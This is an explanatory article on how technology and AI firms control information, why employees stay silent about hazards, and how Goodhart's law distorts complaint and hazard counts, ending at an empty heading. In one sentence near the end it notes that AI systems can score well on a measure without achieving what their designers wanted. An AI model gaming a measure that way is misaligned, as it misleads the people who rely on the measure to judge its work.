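# Information control, employee dissent and Goodhart's law in large technology firms

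## What information control and dissent mean inside a technology firm

Information control is the set of rules, contracts, tools and habits a firm uses to decide what its staff may know, write, publish or say. Every large technology firm practises it, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. It also affects safety, because employees are often the first to see that a product is dangerous. An engineer who tests an AI model before release sees failures that customers, journalists and regulators have not had a chance to see. At a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, staff may work with a model for months before anyone outside can try it.

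What the engineer knows then has to reach others, perhaps first a team lead, then an executive who can delay the launch, then the board, which can overrule the executive, and eventually regulators and the public. At each step, someone has to decide to speak, and the firm's rules have to let them. People may also soften the warning as they pass it up, so that "it gives lethal advice" becomes "some edge cases remain". An executive who hears of no problem cannot tell whether none exists or whether nobody passed it on.

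### Voice, silence and the rest of the vocabulary

Suppose an engineer is testing a medical chatbot that launches on Friday and finds that it will recommend a lethal dose of a common painkiller to anyone who claims to be a nurse.

If the engineer tells the product manager, that is *voice*, an employee's voluntary statement of a concern or idea to someone at work who could act on it. If the engineer says nothing because the team is already behind schedule, that is *silence*, which means withholding a concern or idea that could matter. A colleague who never saw the test results is not silent in this sense, because they have nothing to withhold. The silent engineer and the colleague look identical in any count of complaints, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

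*Dissent* is open disagreement with a firm's decision or policy, expressed inside or outside the firm. An engineer who argues at a staff meeting that a Friday deadline is too early is dissenting. Dissent doesn't have to involve a secret or a danger; people also dissent over pay and office moves.

To *leak* is to pass non-public information to an outsider without the firm's permission, as the engineer does by emailing the test results to a reporter. *Whistleblowing* is reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, such as a regulator, the board or the press. The email to the reporter is therefore both, and taking the same results to the medicines regulator would also be whistleblowing. Sending a gadget blog photographs of an unreleased phone is only a leak. Writing to the board about the painkiller is whistleblowing but not a leak, because the board is part of the firm.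 A log of file transfers records the file and the recipient but not the sender's reason, so it is little help in telling these cases apart.

*Retaliation* is punishing someone for raising a concern, whatever reason the firm officially gives. The engineer's manager, annoyed at the delay, moves the engineer to a dead-end project and calls it a reorganisation. A *chilling effect* occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear consequences, whether or not the firm punishes anyone. A second engineer sees the reorganisation and deletes a draft email about a different fault. Chilling effects are hard to document because nobody has acted against the second engineer, so there is no victim to interview or decision to appeal.

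### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people are under pressure to improve it. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made this observation at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had recently begun to target the money supply, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had so far had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives as the original formulation. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist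 Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the spread of auditing in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that both the people under a target and the authority that set it adapt to it, a point that applies directly to firms. Once the authority has announced a target, it wants to show that it has met it, and it may ignore manipulation it notices so that it can claim success.

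A firm cannot observe risk directly, so it tracks measurable proxies, such as the number of complaints or leaks, or the number of alarming sentences in its documents. A manager who has to reduce complaints can fix their causes or make complaining unpleasant, and the count falls either way. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, drawn from a few years of monetary policy. It does not imply that managers will discourage complaints, so one has to check case by case whether technology firms behave this way.

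### Why firms keep secrets

Nor is secrecy suspect in itself. Some of the reasons for it are very good.

Protecting trade secrets is the most familiar reason for a firm to control information. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a firm that lets its designs circulate freely may have no claim when a rival obtains them. The danger can come from inside the firm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes a federal grand jury's indictment of Linwei Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets from Google. Prosecutors alleged that Ding took AI technology while secretly working for two companies based in China.

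An AI company's most valuable secret may be the files that hold its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the monitoring on the developer's servers. A thief with some skill can also train the safeguards away. People who worry about dangerous AI therefore have more reason than most to want access to the weights restricted, and a security team's work to restrict it is part of safety work.

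Information control at a technology firm includes protecting users' private data. Federal prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a third man over a scheme to give Saudi officials private information from users' accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. The users of interest to the Saudi government included dissidents and critics, according to the case page *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Leaking their information could endanger them, which is one reason for a firm to restrict employees' access to user data.

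Legal privilege generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, made for the purpose of legal advice, from disclosure to the other side in a lawsuit. It lets clients speak candidly, so a company that wants to know whether it is liable for an injury can tell its lawyers even the most damaging facts. The company may lose the protection if the lawyers' memo circulates widely or reaches a reporter. Firms therefore have a reason to restrict who reads a legal assessment of a hazard, but they also have a temptation to route awkward facts through a lawyer to keep them confidential.

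A recent case at OpenAI shows how seriously firms and governments take the threat from insiders. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. According to the criminal complaint, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or join meetings there. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired him. The FBI's director called protecting American AI one of the bureau's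 highest counterintelligence priorities.

The espionage theory has little support so far. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single count of secretly recording private talks, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial begins on January 20, 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Prosecutors argued that he was a flight risk, pointing to a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. In late November, though, Judge Alex Tse granted release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story that we're talking about right now", at a hearing covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors objected that the defence was wrongly treating their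 investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

Whatever the jury decides, a person can object to hidden microphones and still worry about information control. According to the complaint, the confidential business in the room covered proprietary research, product plans, dealings with government, and non-public facts about OpenAI's technical progress and capabilities. A rival would want all of that. The harder problem is that an employee who thought a model was unsafe might well need to mention some of it too, since it is difficult to explain why a model is dangerous without describing what it can do.

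The overlap between real secrets and safety warnings is arguably small. The engineer with the medical chatbot can tell a regulator about the lethal dose without handing over weights, source code or customers' names. Many safety concerns seem to be like this, which suggests that a narrow rule could protect the real secrets without blocking most warnings. The firm replies that rivals can learn how far along a model is from even a bare test result, and that attackers can learn about an unfixed flaw. This is sometimes true, and it is a good reason to take care over who hears the warning and when, but a much weaker reason to bar all outsiders from ever hearing it.

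### Google in 2018 and 2019

For much of its history, Google trusted its employees more than most large companies did. Employees could read much of the company's internal documentation, argue on internal mailing lists, and question the founders at a weekly all-staff meeting called TGIF. They were expected to keep these discussions inside the company.

That understanding came under strain in 2018. In the spring, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Google's work on Project Maven and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. Google was supplying the Pentagon programme with machine learning to analyse drone footage. About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, a pledge it dropped in February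 2025. On November 1, some 20,000 workers walked out of Google offices around the world over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The New York Times had reported the week before that Google gave an executive a $90 million exit package after finding a misconduct accusation against him credible. Within days of the walkout, Google ended compulsory arbitration for individual harassment claims.

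Employee dissent got results at Google in 2018, but both protests became public. Newspapers had the Maven letter within weeks, and the walkout took place in front of cameras. Managers could reasonably conclude that open debate at work leads to bad press, and employees that bad press is what changes decisions. If managers respond by restricting debate, employees have more reason to go to the press, which in turn gives managers more reason to restrict debate.

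In August 2019 Google issued community guidelines that discouraged staff from disrupting the working day with heated arguments over politics or the news, and reminded them that their main responsibility was to do the job they were hired for. The company attributed the change to rising incivility on its internal forums. That November Pichai cut TGIF, the company-wide meeting, from weekly to monthly and limited it to product and business matters, telling staff that people were making a coordinated effort to leak what was said there. Some employees thought the company's real worry was organising. Both explanations could be correct. But such guidelines reduce visible argument whether or not anyone has changed their mind, so a calmer mailing list afterwards is weak evidence that staff had fewer concerns.

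### The mechanisms

Discussion guidelines are among the milder ways a firm can control information. Contracts are stricter. A confidentiality agreement forbids a person to disclose the company's non-public information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true. Monitoring software and leak investigations help a firm find out who shared what with whom. Firing an employee for breaking an information rule also warns the others. Publication review, in which the company checks staff research before it can appear outside, lets managers delay, change or block a finding. Rules about writing aim to keep damaging sentences out of messages that the firm might have to hand over in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must produce its relevant documents. When a worried employee resigns, what outsiders then learn depends on how free that person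 feels to talk. Internal reporting channels and whistleblower law are meant to counter these controls by giving employees someone to tell and some protection when they do.

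## How Goodhart's law applies to what employees say

Executives can count leaks, critical press stories and written complaints. They can also read staff-survey scores and ask their lawyers which documents would look bad in court. They can't observe a hazard that an employee knows about but has never reported.

Executives here can observe only what people say or write, and speech is usually easier to change than a product. Fixing a medical chatbot that recommends lethal doses could take months and delay the launch, while a stern reminder about confidentiality takes an afternoon. Managers who choose the reminder aren't always cynical. A manager who sincerely asks the team to bring solutions instead of problems will hear about fewer problems, including those that nobody on the team knows how to solve.

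### An invented example with 40 hazards

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose staff know of 40 hazards in a product and report 20 of them to executives. The chief executive asks for fewer reports, and a year later the number has fallen to 10.

Hazard reports might fall from 20 to 10 because engineers fixed half of the 40 hazards staff knew about. Staff would still be reporting half of the hazards they know about, leaving 10 unreported. Reports would also fall to 10 if engineers fixed nothing and staff became too frightened to report more than a quarter of the hazards, leaving 30 unreported.

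| | Known hazards | Share reported | Reports | Unreported hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| After fixes | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| After fear | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |
| After some fixes and more openness | 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 |

The number of reports is the number of known hazards multiplied by the share that staff report. From the count alone, an executive who sees 10 reports can't tell whether hazards have been fixed or staff are afraid to report them. The count is more misleading in the last row, where reports rise from 20 to 24, which looks like a deterioration, even though unreported hazards fall from 20 to 6.

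To tell these cases apart, the executive needs information from outside the reporting system. Suppose an auditor who hasn't seen the reports finds 12 of the hazards that staff know about. If staff had already reported 6 of the 12, they are probably reporting about half of what they know, so 10 reports imply about 20 hazards. If they had reported only 3, they are probably reporting about a quarter, and 10 reports imply about 40. This estimate of the total is rough, and it will be too low if the auditor tends to find the same obvious hazards that staff are most willing to report.

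### Drug errors in eight hospital units

In a well-known hospital study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected units with good leadership and good working relationships to have fewer drug errors, but those units had higher error figures.

The study covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reviewing patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have. The rates ran from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, 159 returned a survey about their unit. Staff in units with higher detected error rates tended to rate their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a rank correlation of .74) and to think their unit performed better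 (.76). The association became slightly stronger after controlling for the severity of illness, so sicker patients don't explain it.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their mistakes. The best support for this is that errors the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports correlated .79 with coaching, while errors that also appeared in the charts correlated .31, which was not statistically significant. If the well-led units had been more careless, their charts should also have contained more errors.

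A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". A Harvard Magazine article on the same research quoted another nurse who felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

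The study covered only eight units, though, and the survey's score for willingness to report had a correlation of only .55 with the error rate, which was not significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors staff made from the errors anyone detected. The study shows that a count of reports can depend heavily on how safe people feel, which is the weakness behind Goodhart's law. It doesn't show whether managers would exploit that weakness to meet a target, because the investigators were counting errors for research and nobody had told the nurse managers to bring the count down. A nurse who admits a slip is also in a different position from an engineer who criticises a launch that the boss wants, although speaking up doesn't look any easier for the engineer.

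The result matters for how people read other safety figures. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, used reported medication errors to study whether nurses' safety habits help more when nurses trust their managers and use standard treatment plans. A low count of reported errors could mean that nurses made few errors or that they didn't report the ones they made.

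### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Each can affect what employees say, as the invented workplace cases below illustrate.

*Regressional Goodhart* can occur without any misbehaviour. The proxy is the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose the head of engineering at a technology firm promotes the managers whose teams agree most strongly in a survey that they can raise concerns. Some of these managers run open teams, and others were lucky in the week of the survey. If openness and noise both follow bell curves and vary equally, a team that scores ten points above average is typically only five points above average in openness. An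 executive who knows this can discount the scores, and the promoted managers are still better than average.

This is reassuring only for some distributions of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds a weak form of the law when the noise follows a bell curve. If the noise instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. For the head of engineering, this would mean that teams with perfect scores were less open than teams with good ones, perhaps because a few managers had told their staff what to answer.

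With *extremal Goodhart*, the proxy works over its usual range and breaks down outside it. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is too strong for it. Complaints may work similarly. Among teams that file between five and fifteen safety complaints a year, those that file five may well have the safer products. But a team of a hundred people that files none has more likely given up on filing, so an executive who extends the trend to zero would probably be wrong to conclude that its products are the safest.

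*Causal Goodhart* occurs when the firm intervenes on the measure, or on a link between the goal and the measure, and so breaks the connection between them. Suppose an engineer who is worried about a hazard posts about it on an internal forum, which raises the number of critical posts. If the firm closes the forum, the number drops to zero but the hazard remains. A firm can also break the connection without meaning any harm. If it replaces a single-line complaint box with a four-page form to get better information, a drop in complaints may reflect the longer form rather than fewer problems.

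In *adversarial Goodhart*, other people game the measure to serve their own aims. If executives tie managers' bonuses to low complaint counts, a manager can ask engineers to mention problems over coffee instead of writing them in the tracker, or can refile complaints as suggestions. Paying for complaints can also be gamed. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, an engineer who earns a bounty for each hazard report can split one hazard into five tickets. This is probably the most important variant in a large firm, because several layers of managers stand between an executive and a hazard, and their careers may depend on the count.

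The psychologist Donald Campbell described much the same problem in public administration. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) wrote that when people rely more heavily on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, it comes under greater "corruption pressures" and becomes likelier to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The paper appeared in a journal four years after Goodhart's talk, but Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell noted the problem first and that Goodhart did so independently.

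One of Campbell's examples is close to the workplace case. Some American cities judged their police by the share of recorded crimes they solved. Officers could raise the share by not recording a citizen's complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime. Outsiders could hardly check, because there was no independent record of complaints. Because of the same pressure, burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed.

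Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but it suggests that pressure on a count can do harm beyond making the count inaccurate. When a manager teaches a team not to file complaints, the executive no longer gets an accurate number, and the team also gets out of the habit of reporting. Campbell also thought Chicago's census figures were more trustworthy than its voting figures, even though precautions against electoral fraud were much heavier, because jobs and money had long depended on the votes and hardly at all on the census. By the same reasoning, staff are likely to answer a survey most honestly before anyone's bonus depends on the results.

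### Paying for what the firm can measure

Reports can also stop coming in without anyone manipulating a metric. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In one example, a homeowner can see whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor has limited attention to divide between finishing on time and getting the details right, finds them equally tiring, and will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. The work is worthless if the details get no attention.

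On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide the time however the homeowner asks, so the homeowner gets some speed and some attention to detail. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on detail and takes the same effort, so the contractor attends only to speed and the work is worthless. A penalty for speed would instead make the contractor neglect the schedule and do less work overall. The best contract in this model therefore has no incentive pay, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

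An engineer at an AI company is in a similar position. Launch dates are easier to measure than the effort spent looking for hazards, and a bonus for launching on time draws attention away from that effort. After a while the engineer has no concerns to withhold, so encouraging them to speak up won't produce the missing warnings. In the invented example, staff who had noticed only 20 of the 40 hazards and reported half of those would also have filed 10 reports.

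The result is stark because it rests on stark assumptions. In practice, engineers often care about safety for its own sake, and the two tasks sometimes help each other, as when automated tests both speed up a launch and expose faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when the tasks help each other in this way. They also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else, which is an argument for having a safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launch dates.

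### Rewarding agreement

Some employees look for hazards and report them, but adjust what they say to suit the boss. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why sensible firms might produce such employees. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the logic of Prendergast's model in plain steps.

A boss wants to know some quantity, such as how often a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. An employee can investigate, and the harder the employee works, the more accurate their estimate will be. The boss also has a cruder estimate. Since nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing the two estimates, and so rewards the employee for coming close to the boss's. This encourages effort, because careful work tends to bring the employee's estimate closer to the truth, and the boss's estimate is usually fairly close to the truth too.

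But an employee can also come close to the manager's estimate by finding out what it is. Suppose an engineer's tests show dangerous advice in 10% of risky conversations, but the engineer has gathered that the manager expects 2% and so reports 4%. The manager gives the engineer's report three times the weight of their own guess. With an honest report, the manager would have settled on 8%. With the shaded one, the manager settles on 3.5%, and is more confident than before because two apparently independent estimates nearly agree. The manager has in effect counted their own guess twice. If the engineer had reported 2%, the manager would have learned nothing from the tests.

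The manager could correct for the shading only by knowing how much there was. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show instead that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. Prendergast's model therefore shows that paying for agreement can corrupt reports, but not that paying for performance must. A manager who promotes people with "good judgement" may be rewarding agreement without noticing.

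Another objection, from Overcoming Bias, is that a boss in the model should hide their opinion until the employee has reported, whereas real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men tend to make their opinions known. One explanation it offers is that these bosses have their own bosses, who might see disagreement from subordinates as a sign of incompetence. If so, a warning may get weaker at each level of management. CBIA's *Are 'Yes Men' Killing Your Company's Projects?* (2014) offers some evidence of this from ordinary projects. It summarises research, based on 14 earlier investigations, which found that people at all levels of a company misreport how projects are going, partly for the sake of their careers.

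The boss's response to bad news also matters. An engineer who expects a warning to end a year's work has a reason to wait and hope. A firm could encourage early warnings by promising to continue some projects even when the news is bad, but that would be a terrible promise where lives are at risk. The firm can instead reward the person who brought the warning, and protect their job and standing if the project ends.

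### When leaders want silence

So far, the executives have wanted to know about hazards but have misread what reached them. Other executives may prefer that nobody finds out. If an executive threatens the engineer to keep customers from learning about the lethal dose, and the engineer stays quiet, the executive gets the intended result. Goodhart's law adds little to our understanding of this kind of suppression, because no measure has diverged from its goal.

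Goodhart's law fits leaks less well than it fits complaints. A firm that hunts for leakers is usually trying to prevent the damage leaks cause, such as a rival reading its plans, and isn't normally using leaks to estimate how dangerous its products are. If leaks fall, it has got what it wanted. The law becomes relevant when someone takes a lack of leaks or complaints as evidence that a product is safe, and that person may not be the one who suppressed them. For example, if a vice-president deliberately buries complaints, the board may read the low count as good news. The law is probably most useful for understanding the board's mistake, which is relying on a proxy that no longer works.

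Other leaders would rather not know the truth, so they neither plan the silence nor honestly misread the complaint count. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models how denial spreads through an organisation and finds that it is contagious when one person's denial harms the others. Roughly, the worse a colleague's wishful thinking makes the future, the more painful it is to look at that future realistically. Such a leader might gratefully accept a low complaint count without asking why it is low.

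Applying Goodhart's law to AI firms is an interpretation. AI researchers usually apply the term to AI systems, which can score well on a measure without achieving what their designers wanted. Employees who write about their firms seldom use it. They tend to describe a contract, a manager or a launch they thought came too soon, and a single account can often be consistent with both suppression and a misleading measure.

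Evidence about what leaders knew and wanted would help to distinguish a misleading measure from suppression. If leaders wrote internally that a model was ready because complaints were down, that would point to a misleading measure. If they told staff to keep a known fault from the board, or banned discussion of a hazard just after receiving a full description of it, that would point to suppression. The scope of a rule also helps. A firm that closes a noisy forum but leaves the routes to the board and the regulator open may only want fewer arguments. Closing those routes too is harder to explain innocently.

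How leaders respond to the offer of a better measure may be the strongest evidence of whether a low count of reports has misled them or they want silence. Misled executives should want an anonymous survey, or an independent evaluator who can look for hazards that staff haven't reported, while those who want silence have good reason to refuse. A single refusal proves little, since outside testers cost money and may see real secrets. But if a firm repeatedly turns down checks that would cost little and expose no secrets, it is hard to believe that its leaders were misled.

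## What research finds about why employees stay silent

Management scholars and psychologists have studied for decades why employees who know about a problem at work keep it to themselves. They have done most of this research in ordinary workplaces such as banks and restaurants. They find that fear of dismissal is part of the reason, but a smaller part than one might expect.

### How silence becomes normal

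In *Organizational silence* (2000), management scholars Morrison and Milliken tried to explain why a whole workforce, not just a few timid people, might withhold what it knows. Their model starts with top managers.

Managers tend to find the news that their plan is failing more threatening when it comes from a subordinate. They may ignore it, dismiss it as inaccurate or attack the credibility of the person who brought it. Many managers also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees look after themselves first, that senior people know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

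These fears and beliefs shape how the firm runs. A manager who thinks staff are selfish and badly informed sees little point in asking them anything, so senior people make decisions among themselves and the firm creates few channels for criticism. When an engineer objects to a change, the manager assumes that the engineer feels threatened by it. When the manager does want an opinion, he or she usually asks someone likely to agree. In a shorter account of the model, *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken add that the beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because staff become less committed and less trusting when managers shut them out.

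In the final step, employees compare notes and come to share the view that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, which Morrison and Milliken call a climate of silence. This view can be wrong. For example, someone might argue against a decision and soon afterwards miss an expected promotion, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Colleagues hear about it and conclude that the firm punishes critics. Morrison and Milliken expect such views to be strongest where employees resemble each other, stay for years and depend on each other's work, because these employees talk to each other more. They also expect more silence in firms with many layers of management.

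Top managers may then interpret the silence as consensus. In the model, nobody has set a target for complaints or told anyone to keep the number down, so a complaint count can stop tracking risk well before anyone applies the pressure that Goodhart described.

Morrison and Milliken built the model from earlier research on feedback and group behaviour and did not test it as a whole. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. That makes the climate look common, but we can't tell from the survey whether managers' fears produce it.

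### What people keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes at a large city university. They worked in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

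Fifteen people had kept quiet about the competence of a colleague or boss, the most common subject. Fourteen had kept quiet about faults in how the organisation worked, and eight about ethics or fairness. Most gave more than one reason for staying silent.

| Reason for staying silent | People (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
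| A structure or culture closed to criticism | 12 |
| Damage to a working relationship | 11 |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 10 |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Harm to someone else | 8 |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

Punishment is near the bottom of the table. Several of the reasons above it involve losses, such as losing a colleague's goodwill, that can happen without the firm imposing them and that a tribunal could not easily reverse. Milliken and colleagues suggest that such a loss might grow as a person with a reputation for making trouble stops hearing things informally, finds it harder to get help, and then does the job less well. A manager can then write a negative performance review that is accurate but incomplete.

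Of the 34 who had stayed silent, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. This suggests that a serious hazard can stay hidden even when many people have seen it.

The percentages are less reliable than the list of reasons. The interviewees volunteered for a study that they knew was about speaking to superiors, and when they were asked whether something had ever happened, a single instance was enough for a yes. They were also explaining their own past behaviour, and may have found it more comfortable to remember a warning as useless than themselves as afraid.

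### Bosses and unwritten rules

If managers' reactions teach employees to keep quiet, employees should speak up more under better managers. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, tested this in a chain of casual restaurants. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager's behaviour and their own willingness to speak up, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months.

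In both parts of the research, people spoke up more when their manager showed openness, which roughly meant taking an interest in their ideas and acting on them. An inspiring leadership style predicted speaking up less consistently. Openness probably encourages people to speak up through *psychological safety*, a team's shared belief that its members can do so without being punished or humiliated. This may also explain why some nurses in Edmondson's hospital study were more willing to report drug errors. Detert and Burris measured each person's own sense of safety, using items such as "It is safe for me to speak up around here". Among the shift managers, openness no longer predicted speaking up once the researchers accounted for this sense of safety.

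The effects were modest. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a research summary for practitioners, leaders' behaviour explained an extra 6% of the variation in voice in the large survey. Among the shift managers, it explained 2% after controlling for how much they had spoken up before. In the large survey, the same people rated their manager and themselves at the same time, so cheerful employees might have rated both generously. Detert and Burris thought that openness might matter more where people can't easily leave. A cook can take the same skills to another restaurant, but leaving is harder for an engineer who has unvested shares or expertise that only a few AI companies want.

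Senior leaders, as well as immediate bosses, affect whether employees speak up. In interviews for Detert and Treviño's *Speaking up to higher-ups* (2010), employees cited leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own managers when explaining why speaking up seemed risky or futile. A supportive team lead may therefore do little to encourage an engineer to object to a launch that the engineer thinks a vice-president wants.

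Some silence has little to do with any particular boss. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. The research started with interviews at a large multinational technology company. More than 230 employees there described times when they had or had not spoken up, Edmondson recounts in *The importance of psychological safety* (HR Magazine). Many had withheld suggestions for improving a work process, which one would expect a company to welcome.

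Detert and Edmondson identified five of these beliefs, and found in later studies that they helped explain silence beyond the factors researchers already knew about. Employees believe that proposing a change will offend whoever created the current arrangement, that they need solid data or a solution before speaking up, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up harms a career. The belief about solid data is probably the most harmful to safety, because early signs of a hazard are often a few odd test results with no known fix.

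An employee who follows such a rule may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the paper as saying that speaking up can seem "risky because it seems wrong or out of place". If these beliefs come from early socialisation, as some researchers propose, people bring them to a new job, and even an excellent manager will need time to undo them. The evidence is still thin. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives*, a later paper that extends the idea from individuals to teams, called Detert and Edmondson's work the only study on the subject.

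### Fear and futility

An engineer who is sure that nobody will punish a warning may still not give one after seeing the last three change nothing. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) argues that fear and futility affect different behaviours. It draws on the idea from psychology that people have one system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding harm. Voice depends more on the reward system, so people speak when they expect to have an impact, while silence depends more on the harm-avoidance system, so people hold back when they feel unsafe.

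Sherf and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis, pooling the results of earlier studies from 162 papers, and replicated the findings by surveying people repeatedly over six months. Voice was more strongly related to perceived impact, and silence to psychological safety. How much people spoke up and how much they held back were "virtually independent", according to a summary on Research Square.

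The studies compare totals, so an engineer can both report more problems and withhold more problems than a colleague, even though nobody can do both with the same problem. For example, one engineer might notice ten problems in a month, report six and keep quiet about four, while a colleague notices two, reports one and keeps quiet about the other.

The same arithmetic is a reason for some caution, because people who notice more problems will tend to report more and withhold more, which could mask a real tendency for one to replace the other. According to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, researchers before 2021 were split roughly evenly over whether voice and silence are opposites. Voice and silence seem to be opposites for a single hazard on a single day, but largely separate as habits. The six-month study is stronger evidence than most in this field because it tested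 for reverse causation, such as people coming to feel safer after they speak up and get a fair hearing.

If engineers at an AI company think that reporting a hazard will never delay a launch, a promise not to retaliate may not persuade many more of them to report one, even if they believe the promise. In the 2003 interviews, slightly more people mentioned futility than punishment. The modest effects in the restaurant study are also consistent with this, because feeling safe may have less influence on how much people speak up than believing it will make a difference.

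To make warnings seem worthwhile, executives have to act on some of them and let staff see the result. This is harder than making a promise and will sometimes cause delays. A survey of psychological safety won't show whether executives have done this, so a company could score well and still not hear about a dangerous model. Researchers have also begun to ask whether a team can feel too safe. Psych Safety lists a 2026 framework by Cangiano for the "dark side" of psychological safety.

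Exhaustion may also play a part. Sherf and colleagues found that silence was more closely associated with burnout than voice was. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies covering 34,975 people, found a correlation of .36 between burnout and keeping quiet, counting both more silence and less voice. Exhausted people may lack the energy to argue, or holding worries in may exhaust them. If exhaustion does cause silence, the last weeks before a launch are a poor time to rely on engineers to volunteer bad news.

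### What happens to people who speak up

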